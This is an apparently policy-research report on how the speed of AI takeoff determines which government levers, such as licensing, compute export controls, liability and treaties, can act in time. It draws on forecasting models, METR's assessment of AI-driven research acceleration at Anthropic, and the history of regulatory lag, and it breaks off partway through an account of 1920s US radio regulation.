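# How AI takeoff speed affects which governance levers keep their force

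## What are takeoff speed and governance levers?

AI takeoff is the period between the first AI systems that can automate AI research and the first that outperform the best human experts in every field. A governance lever is a way for a public authority to change what AI developers or users do, such as a licence requirement, an export ban or a court order. A lever needs time to take effect, and the authority must be able to withhold something the developer wants. A quick takeoff can end before a lever takes effect. It can also weaken the lever if AI makes a developer so rich or self-sufficient that it no longer needs what the authority controls.

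The idea of takeoff rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems that do AI research help build better systems, which then do that research better. If each round is faster than the last, the result is very rapid progress, called an intelligence explosion. Researchers disagree about how strong the loop would be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US policy institute RAND, describes three positions. Some researchers expect steady improvement that outsiders can watch over several years. Others expect the loop to compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside the laboratories before any product reaches the public. A third group thinks that scarce hardware, data or ideas will slow progress, so that a decade or more separates AI that can fully automate research from superintelligence, AI far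 better than people at nearly everything. The most informative data would show how much of their own research the leading companies have automated, but those companies keep it private.

### Speed and timeline

The timeline is the wait before takeoff begins. Takeoff speed describes how quickly takeoff then proceeds, and a short wait can precede a slow takeoff or a long wait a fast one. Suppose AI first becomes able to automate AI research in 2028 and passes the best experts in the last remaining field in 2036. This takeoff is early but slow. Governments get little notice, but they then have eight years to watch, legislate and correct mistakes. Suppose instead that AI reaches the first milestone in March 2045 and the second in May. This takeoff is late but fast. Governments have had nearly two decades to prepare, but they will probably not have time to finish any preparations still incomplete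 in March.

Forecasters distinguish between when AI will match a superhuman AI researcher and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. METR's *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026), from a group that measures AI capabilities, forecasts only the first. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers both, with milestones that run from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

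Sources disagree about whether early takeoffs also tend to be slow. OpenAI argued that they do, in a statement posted on the Alignment Forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. It cited "compute overhang", meaning that if the key ideas arrive late, the world will already have a large stock of chips, and developers can scale the new systems up at once. Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) argued in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* that a longer wait instead implies more gradual progress from today's AI. Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Martin and colleagues count much of the progress from present systems as takeoff. If takeoff starts only when AI can automate AI research, most of that progress belongs to the timeline before takeoff, and the overhang argument is more relevant than theirs to what happens afterwards.

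### Two ways of measuring speed

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by how much time passes between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic test of takeoff speed in 2018, which is recorded in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. The four-year period has to end first because, in a growing economy, every one-year doubling sits inside some four-year doubling, so without this condition every takeoff would count as slow.

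Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very quick. Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19 per cent a year, but takes about 23 years to double at 3 per cent. A faster takeoff would have almost no precedent. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output back to prehistory for doublings that were not preceded by a doubling over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases, both between 10,000 BC and 3,000 BC, and the records for the earlier one are sparse.

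The same events can count as a fast takeoff under Bostrom's definition and a slow one under Christiano's. Suppose AI still short of human level doubles world output between 2030 and 2034. In 2035 a laboratory reaches human-level AI and, within three days, superintelligence. World output then doubles again within a year.

The reverse can happen too. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI may improve gradually but remain too small a part of the economy to affect total output noticeably until late. In an invented example, world output produced without AI starts at 100 and grows 3 per cent a year, while output produced by AI starts at 0.02 and grows tenfold every year. Total output is then 103 after one year, 108 after two, 129 after three and 313 after four. It more than doubles in the fourth year, after growing by only about a third over the previous four years. This takeoff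 is fast by Christiano's test, but Bostrom would call it slow if the underlying systems had taken twenty years to get from human level to superintelligence.

A government watching growth figures would have had four years' warning in the first case and almost none in the second, where only someone who could see inside the laboratories would have known. Sarma and colleagues note that the definitions diverge in this way when capability rises inside laboratories before deployment.

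Other authors choose different endpoints. In a 2023 report for the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point when it could readily automate 100 per cent. Davidson's takeoff therefore ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so a three-year estimate for one neither supports nor contradicts a three-year estimate for the other.

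In this report, a slow takeoff lasts more than five years, a medium one between six months and five years, and a fast one less than six months. These categories use calendar time because parliaments, courts and chip factories work to the calendar whatever the growth rate. Much of what AI safety writers call "slow takeoff", a transformation over a few years, is medium on this scale.

### Six levers

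The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines a "lever" as any tool an important actor can use to shape advanced AI, including company safety policies, strikes and boycotts. The six levers discussed here get their force from public authority.

Market access rules are conditions that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. Legislatures write them and regulators enforce them. A developer depends on customers, so if it refuses to comply it loses the market, or risks a fine if it sells anyway. According to BISI's *Global Fragmentation of AI Governance and Regulation*, the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment and register in an EU database before sale, and its heaviest fines, for prohibited practices, reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

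Technical standards specify how to test, document or secure a system. Expert bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization draft them, and legislators give them force by accepting compliance as evidence that a product is lawful. A developer needs proof that regulators, insurers and customers will accept, so if it ignores the standard, it has to persuade them in some other way.

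Liability law makes those legally responsible for harm pay for it. Legislatures and courts control this lever, and it works on developers that have money, insurance or property within a court's reach. If a developer skips precautions and someone is harmed, it risks a claim for damages, and the court can have its assets seized if it refuses to pay.

Controls on computing power, or compute, cover the chips, data centres and electricity that developers need to train and run AI. The governments that hold these controls are those with part of the supply chain on their territory. *Advanced AI Governance* lists the United States for the chip designer Nvidia, Taiwan for the manufacturer TSMC and the Netherlands for ASML, which builds the machines that print advanced chips. A developer that rejects a government's conditions cannot lawfully get the hardware, and a supplier that delivers it anyway faces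 penalties.

The executive issues direct orders, often under emergency or national security law, and the courts can review them. A government may order a developer to hand over information, secure a model or stop a training run. The developer depends on legal permission to operate, and on staff and buildings that the police can reach. A developer that refuses can face an injunction, prosecution or, at the extreme, nationalisation.

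Treaties bind states, and each state must turn its commitments into rules for its own developers. A reluctant government is under pressure to comply because it needs trade, technology or restraint from the other members, which can respond to a breach with sanctions. A state can also decline to join and accept whatever penalties the others are willing to impose. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), an expert survey on European AI policy, most respondents thought strong global instruments by the end of the decade were highly desirable but rated their probability much lower. Most also expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within ten years.

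### Home countries and buyer countries

A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI systems, is headquartered and incorporated in one country. That country's government can send inspectors, order a halt or take over the firm. It can also regulate internal use, meaning the company's own use of its models, including for AI research. A country that only buys the product can block its sale there and let injured citizens sue.

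A buyer country's levers depend on sales, so it has nothing to refuse when a developer keeps its best model to itself and uses it to build a successor. The country can still threaten the developer's income from older products, but that threat works only while the developer values the income more than its lead.

The lists in *Advanced AI Governance* show the asymmetry. The US list includes export controls, secrecy orders, nationalisation, presidential emergency powers and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The EU list consists of the AI Act, European standards and liability rules, although the AI Act may also influence conduct abroad. Britain, home of Google DeepMind, has secrecy orders, export controls and an investment-screening law. The Netherlands fits neither description well, since it can withhold chipmaking machines from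 developers it has no other authority over.

A government that holds a lever may not want to use it. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, argues that the United States has no reason to bind its AI companies by treaty, since it could regulate them at home, and that for now it would rather protect them from any regulation. It also argues that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The governments with the most direct control over frontier developers are therefore also the ones whose consent a treaty most needs.

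### Earlier attempts to match strategy to takeoff

In August 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord noted that people had argued much more about which takeoff speed was likely than about which was desirable. They favoured a slow takeoff, over years or decades, for three reasons. Safety researchers could see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would spread through society and could bring in perhaps hundreds of times as much work as before. Competitors would have time to catch up, which would preserve more of the existing balance of power, though Cotton-Barratt and Ord were unsure whether a world with many powerful AI projects was better overall.

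They concluded that people who can influence the speed should push for a slow takeoff. But they thought technical safety researchers should concentrate on the fast case, because so little other work will get done there that each extra piece counts for more.

The first conclusion has held up reasonably well. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* also judges slow takeoff more likely to end well, but not unambiguously safer, since enormous economic and social change would arrive before AI surpassed people. The second conclusion is harder to apply to governments. Extra effort on fast takeoff helps only if the governance lever can work at that speed, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not discuss which levers can.

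Martin and colleagues came closer to policy. They compared three broad strategies:

- Cooperative Development, in which national and international rules favour trustworthy developers and the spread of defensive technology;
- Strategic Advantage, in which the United States or an alliance takes control of AI development and races ahead;
- Global Moratorium, in which states jointly halt development above some level of capability.

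Their ranking of these depended on how long it will take until AI can fully replace a remote worker and how difficult alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make AI systems reliably act as people intend. Cooperative Development ranked first when timelines are long, and more clearly so when alignment is easy. Strategic Advantage became more favorable when timelines are under about five years and alignment is easy or moderate. They preferred a moratorium when alignment is very hard and timelines are not long, and also when timelines are extremely short, even if alignment is easier.

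The analysis treats takeoff speed as a secondary factor. Slow takeoff suits cooperation, because rules and defences have time to mature, and fast takeoff suits a centralised project that can decide quickly. A fast takeoff also strengthens the case for a moratorium but leaves less time to agree on one, which the analysis considers close to a paradox. The ranking assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle, so it compares how desirable they are more than whether a government could still carry them out. Each strategy also combines several measures. A moratorium, for example, needs a treaty, compute controls and domestic orders together, and the ranking doesn't show which would fail first.

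Sarma and colleagues instead separate policies worth having on any timeline, such as government expertise and the capacity to evaluate models, from those that make sense only on a particular timeline, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements. They add that security measures should respond to a model's demonstrated capabilities, even before its release. This requires access to unreleased models, which governments can demand from developers based in their own country but mostly cannot demand when they buy models from abroad.

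## How fast is AI progress now, and how fast could it become?

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge the pace of AI research from finished products and whatever companies chose to publish. Then Anthropic, a leading developer, let METR examine some of its internal records. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speed-up came from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

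### What METR found at Anthropic

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the measurement behind it. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

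The 1.9 figure depends on how METR handles the data. Alternative analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024, was already fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its public index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The new acceleration therefore seems to come on top of that earlier one. But the earlier one is also a reason for caution, because such a large speed-up apparently came from a new technique,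 with AI doing little of the research.

METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the cause. If METR is right about both the pace and the share, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

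In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that unreleased models rule out a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, because their scores continue along the steeper line. He notes that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen such a jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. A government without access to the unreleased models could not have ruled that out.

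The public cannot check it properly either. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions.

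In August, Anthropic published a risk report that, in METR's view, understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If so, a regulator who waited for the company to announce this might have lost several months.

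### How much of the research AI does

The companies' own reports also point to rapid automation. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In September, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan et al., September 2026), which cites both reports, argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands.

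A share of tasks does not translate directly into speed. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the baseline period, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. More code is useful only if it does something researchers need.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asks how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If half of progress comes from more training compute and half from better software, and compute grows at its old rate, software must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, tripling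 the rate of software progress takes nine times as much labour, because the rate rises with the square root of labour.

Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up, Cotra gets a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to roughly ten because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. By this reasoning, AI must keep adding more labour just to hold progress at twice its old pace. Anthropic staff informally put their own gain at about twelve.

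People still do the most important work in training AI models. METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the central parts of that work, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". By this report's definition, takeoff has not begun, and the present acceleration is part of the period before it.

### The software feedback loop

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) built a simple model of AI progress once AI can do all of the research. They imagine a company that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips stays fixed, and all further progress comes from software, which includes algorithms, training data and ways of using a model after training.

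The loop begins when the AI researchers improve the software. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so the company has more research labour to put into finding the next improvement. That improvement is harder to find because the easier ones have already been found. If labour grows faster than the difficulty, each round takes less time than the last.

The parameter r is the number of times software doubles when research input doubles once. If r is 1, the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and software keeps doubling at a steady pace. If r is above 1, doubling the labour more than doubles software, which supplies more than twice the labour for the next round, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

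In Davidson and Houlden's equations, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λα − β), where S is the level of software. λ reflects the loss when many researchers work in parallel, α the importance of labour compared with experiments, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth speeds up as S rises exactly when λα is greater than β, which means r = λα/β is above 1.

Small differences in r have large effects after several doublings. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months. Their median estimate is that full automation would at first make this eight times faster, so the first doubling would take about eleven days. In the simplest version of the equations, where λα equals 1, the tenth doubling would take about four days if r is 1.2 and more than seven weeks if r is 0.8.

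Acceleration cannot go on forever, because there is a limit to how efficient software can be. The model therefore lowers r with every doubling until r reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden guess that the limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the starting point, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that there is about a 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

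Running the model many times with different values gives about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years' worth of total AI progress in under one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth. The chances of fitting the same progress into four months are about 40 and 10 per cent. Three years of progress is roughly the distance from GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, to the first ChatGPT. Here, the progress would start from systems that already match the best human AI researchers.

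Davidson and Houlden say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers", and the inputs justify their caution. The distance to the limit is mostly guesswork. The estimates of r are based on how quickly human effort has improved software, which may not carry over to AI researchers. The model also assumes that neither the developer nor anyone else restrains the work, so it leaves out pauses for safety checks or legal advice. Other simplifications make the model underestimate progress. For example, the company's compute would probably keep growing, which would add to the progress from software.

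### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

If the software loop proves too weak, AI could still speed up the supply of chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe two more loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build and run more chip factories. They expect AI companies to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and the companies have direct access to their own workflows and data. Chip research involves more varied tasks and physical experiments, and factories need advanced robots.

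| Kind of explosion | What AI must improve | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | Most likely the United States, and the owners of AI chips and algorithms |
| AI-technology | Software and chip technology | Many months to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | About 75% | Also Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and firms in the chip supply chain |
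| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build new factories | About 90% | Possibly China and the Gulf states too, and a broad range of industrial firms |

The percentages assume no interference from regulation, conflict or other human obstacles. They increase down the table because each kind of explosion adds a feedback loop to the ones before it. Davidson and colleagues think robots that can build more robots would very probably sustain acceleration, because doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, and any improvement in their design adds to that. Software improvements, however, might soon become too hard to find.

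The kinds of explosion also differ in how many governments could withhold something the explosion needs. A software explosion could happen inside one American company using chips it already owns, so chip export controls would have little effect in the short run. Most other governments would have to rely on Washington. An AI-technology explosion needs factories and machines in several allied countries, so more governments would have a say. A full-stack explosion needs mines, power plants and building sites, which are visible and take years to complete. It would therefore give governments the most notice, and most of them would have some control over it.

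### The case for slower progress

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against a sudden transformation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. Adoption is only as fast as people and organisations change, which took decades for earlier general-purpose technologies. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rearranged the buildings and the work. Adoption is even slower where errors are dangerous, as in medicine. Developers also learn from real use what their systems get wrong, so slow adoption can hold back capability as well as economic growth.

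The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the software loop needs only one early adopter, the AI company itself. Going from 1 to 26 per cent of internal research in five months is extremely quick adoption by historical standards. This reply works better for the start of takeoff than for its end. Takeoff ends when AI outperforms the best human experts in every field, and an AI company cannot learn on its own servers how patients respond to a new treatment or why a bridge failed. It would need simulations good enough to replace that experience, or AI that learns from far fewer examples than today's AI does.

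There is also evidence that benchmarks overstate AI's ability even at research. METR updated its best-known measure in November 2026 and added tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of developers' recent progress has come from training models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. It is harder to train a model this way to choose a promising research direction. The results did not surprise Kapoor, who welcomed the broader tests.

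*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of AI task horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. A task horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80 per cent success, the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

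A constant gap would be weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because AI that trails the forecast by a fixed factor still reaches the same capabilities somewhat later. A widening gap is stronger evidence, though four months is a short period. OpenAI says its systems routinely finish tasks lasting days, which can be true without contradicting Naam if they fail at such tasks more than one time in five.

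Compute may also limit how much AI researchers can accomplish. Testing an idea for a better model usually means training one, so a company with a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips would have a thousandth as many chips per researcher. Davidson and Houlden assume that more labour can make up for scarce compute without limit, and they acknowledge that this assumption is important. If labour and compute matter equally, their 900-fold increase in labour speeds up research 30-fold. If some experiments have to be large, the speed-up reaches a ceiling much earlier, however many AI researchers the company adds.

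Researchers who expect a faster takeoff answer that experiments could use compute much more efficiently. AI researchers told the AI Futures Project that with a tenth of their compute they would make progress only about 40 per cent more slowly. Automated researchers could run smaller tests, choose them better and lose fewer to bugs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details, and a company that has no bottleneck at twice its old pace can still hit one at ten times that pace.

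Ege Erdil, one of the more prominent researchers who expect a longer wait, argued with Matthew Barnett in 2025 that a software explosion would improve algorithms at most tenfold. By Davidson and Houlden's conversion, that is about one year of recent progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI would soon need more or better chips to keep improving quickly, and takeoff could be slow even if it began early.

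Other forecasters had also expected less acceleration. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), experts gave a median chance of 20.5 per cent that growth in effective compute, a combined measure of hardware and software, would triple in speed, and superforecasters gave 18 per cent. Both estimates were conditional on AI having already beaten human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects.

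Several people have since revised their forecasts in response to METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August the most bullish of them had given only a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who devised the economic test of takeoff speed, now predicts very rapid progress very soon. These revisions all respond to the same assessment of one company, so they do not independently confirm it, and most of the best evidence for it remains secret.

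### Slow, medium or fast?

METR measured the approach to takeoff, when people still lead the research, so its twofold figure is compatible with a takeoff of any length.

A slow takeoff, lasting more than five years, is more likely if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's estimates imply about a 40 per cent chance of that. A low r would not be enough by itself, because full automation would still bring an initial burst of progress. Some fields would also have to remain hard to automate for years, because the work needs judgement that developers cannot easily train into AI or experience that they cannot simulate. Today's models are weak at both kinds of work. Takeoff could also last more than five years if progress had to wait for new chip factories.

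The AI Futures Project's published scenarios mostly describe a medium takeoff, which lasts between six months and five years. Its *AI 2027* scenario showed AI going from the full automation of coding to superintelligence in about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that continued, the same takeoff would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Preliminary data from July 2026 raised the estimate to 75 per cent, which would shorten the takeoff to 16 months. Takeoff as this report defines it would be somewhat shorter, because it starts later, when AI can automate all of AI research, and ends before superintelligence. An AI-technology explosion would probably also be medium, since printing large numbers of new chips takes many months.

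A fast takeoff would have to finish in less than six months. If a leading model takes three months to train, there is time to train only two such models one after the other. Shorter training runs, or improvements to models after training, would have to provide the rest of the progress. This is possible, and very rapid progress remains plausible in a version of Davidson and Houlden's model that makes developers retrain from scratch. Their estimate of a 40 per cent chance of three years' progress within four months is the clearest quantitative support for a fast takeoff, but that much progress might still leave AI behind the best experts in some fields. Cotra notes that simple extrapolation from METR's figures, with each speed-up contributing to the next, implies superintelligence within a year. Part of that year would pass before AI could automate all of AI research, so takeoff itself could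 take less than six months.

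## How does a regulator lose its hold when a technology leaps ahead?

A regulator can lose control of an industry because its measure takes effect too late to change the outcome, or because companies stop needing what the regulator can withhold. This report treats these as separate failures because they call for different remedies. A regulator that acts too late needs faster procedures or an earlier start, but neither helps if companies no longer need its permission.

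Suppose a government requires AI developers to pass a safety inspection before they sell a model. If the inspection agency needs a year to hire staff and the first dangerous model is ready in eight months, the agency can't inspect it in time, even though the developer would have complied. If the inspectors are ready in time but the developer only uses the model internally, the rule doesn't apply because the model is never sold.

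A regulator acts too late when its response time is longer than the action window. Response time is how long the regulator takes to notice a problem, decide on a measure, put it in place and see it take effect. The action window runs from the first usable warning to the last point at which the measure can still change the outcome. If a developer reports an alarming test result in January and will have a far more capable model running by October, the window is nine months. A regulator that needs two months to understand the report, five to agree on a rule and four to enforce it will be two months late.

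A developer depends on an authority if it needs something and the authority can withhold it. Either condition can fail without the other. A developer that learns to make its own chips no longer needs a supplier's. A government that loses a court case may be unable to refuse a licence, even if the developer still needs one.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge's 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*, gives the best-known account of why regulators are late. Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge argues that people can change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". In the lateness test, early ignorance delays the first usable warning, so the action window opens later.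 Entrenchment then lengthens the response time, because more people have invested in the technology and will resist changes to it.

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, calls the Collingridge dilemma simply a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. The two ideas overlap but are not the same. A parliament that worked twice as fast would have less of a pacing problem, but it would still know little about the harms of a new technology.

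Neither idea covers lost dependence, in which the developer no longer depends on society. Collingridge's dilemma arises instead because society comes to depend on the technology and so hesitates to restrict it. A government could face both problems at once if its hospitals and army needed a company's AI and the company could easily do without the government's contracts.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) explains why American agencies are slow. Before an agency can issue a rule, it usually has to complete cost-benefit analyses and internal reviews, and its lawyers rewrite the text to survive the lawsuits they expect. Legal scholars call this growing rigidity ossification. In a fast-moving field, the practice that a rule targets may have disappeared by the time the rule takes effect. Dickinson cites Gary Marchant, the legal scholar most closely associated with the pacing problem,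 who described how biotechnology developed faster than the law, and notes that regulators had to apply outdated statutes or improvise with informal guidance.

Informal guidance is quick, but it can leave a regulator worse off later. Cortez (2014), in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, examines the advice that agencies should meet a new technology with "threats", such as warning letters and guidance documents, because these are easier to adjust than binding rules. The US Food and Drug Administration took this approach to computerised medical devices in the late 1980s, and its threats became outdated as computers changed radically. The Federal Communications Commission also began with threats on the internet, but it soon turned them into binding rules and enforced them. Cortez concludes that weak early measures tend to persist until a disaster revives interest in regulation, so an agency should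 use them only briefly, before adopting firmer measures.

A regulator can also lose control by waiting. According to *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, young industries consolidate while regulators gather information, and by the time the regulators can justify a rule, the industry has the political strength to block it. The article proposes that agencies impose moratoria on risky new technologies and use the time to organise experiments on the risks. A moratorium lengthens the action window without changing the agency's response time, but an agency can impose one only while it still has a hold on the industry.

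Dickinson doubts that lawmakers should try to keep pace with technology at all. On this view, the general law of fraud, negligence, property and contract already applies to new tools, and courts can fit broad standards to facts that no legislature foresaw. Statutes written for one technology are prone to capture by large companies and become outdated. Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law from the 1980s that made it an offence to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. Once every office worker had a computer, prosecutors and employers could apply those words to someone who checked personal email against company policy. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021.

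General law can respond faster because nobody has to draft it after the technology arrives. But the computer statute also shows how slow courts can be, since lower courts disagreed about its wording for decades before the Supreme Court settled the matter. General law also acts mostly after someone has suffered harm, which may be good enough for a deceptive advertisement but not for harm that no court could undo.

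### A ten-month measure on an 18-month path

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models AI progress to study whether rival powers could sustain an agreed pause. The model's path for a leading developer that never slows down shows how much a deadline depends on the shape of progress. The path begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering, which the example below treats as the start of takeoff. It ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan sets its length at 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and calls the numbers illustrative, not estimates.

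Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the path to 1 at the end. Its speed is φ(F) × √(xK), where φ(F) is how productive research is with models of that capability, K is the developer's total compute, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Gan assumes that productivity increases tenfold along the path, because better models do better research. Compute doubles every six months, but because speed grows with the square root of compute, this alone doubles the speed only once a year. Together, the two effects make progress about 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning.

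Most of the gain therefore comes late. By Gan's equation, AI has made a quarter of the gain after about 11 months, half after 15, three-quarters after 17 and all of it after 18.

Suppose a government wants a measure in force by the halfway point, since Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger of catastrophe during takeoff comes after it. If the measure takes ten months to prepare, the government has to start by month 5, when AI has made only about 8 per cent of the gain. Officials would then have to act on very little evidence. If they wait until AI has made a quarter of the gain, the measure comes into force in month 21, three months after takeoff has ended.

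The table shows the same path over different lengths of time. A sixty-month takeoff is on the border between medium and slow, and a four-month takeoff is fast.

| Length of takeoff | A quarter of the gain | Half of the gain | Latest start for a ten-month measure | In force if work starts at a quarter of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | Month 37 | Month 50 | Month 40 | Month 47, just in time |
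| 18 months | Month 11 | Month 15 | Month 5 | Month 21, after takeoff |
| 4 months | Month 2.4 | Month 3.3 | 6.7 months before takeoff | Month 12.4, long after takeoff |

In the 60-month case, a government can wait for substantial evidence and still act in time. In the four-month case, it has to begin nearly seven months before takeoff, when perhaps nobody knows it is coming.

These figures assume that a longer or shorter takeoff has the same shape as Gan's, scaled in proportion, which may not be true. If compute still doubled every six months and only the productivity of research were lower or higher throughout, the halfway point would come in month 55 of a 60-month takeoff and 3.1 months into a four-month one. The government could then start as late as month 45 in the slow case, five months later than in the table. In the fast case it would have to start at least 6.9 months before takeoff,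 almost the same as in the table. If progress were steady, with half the gain in half the time, the halfway point of the 18-month takeoff would come in month 9, and the government would have to start a month before takeoff.

### American radio, 1926–27

The US Congress also took roughly ten months to restore control of radio after a court ended it. The Radio Act of 1912 required every station to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. This caused little trouble while there were more frequencies than stations, but broadcasting began in 1921. By November 1925, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States*, almost 600 stations filled every channel in the broadcast band, and another 175 had applied. The Secretary, Herbert Hoover, had been coping by assigning each station a frequency and limiting its power and hours.

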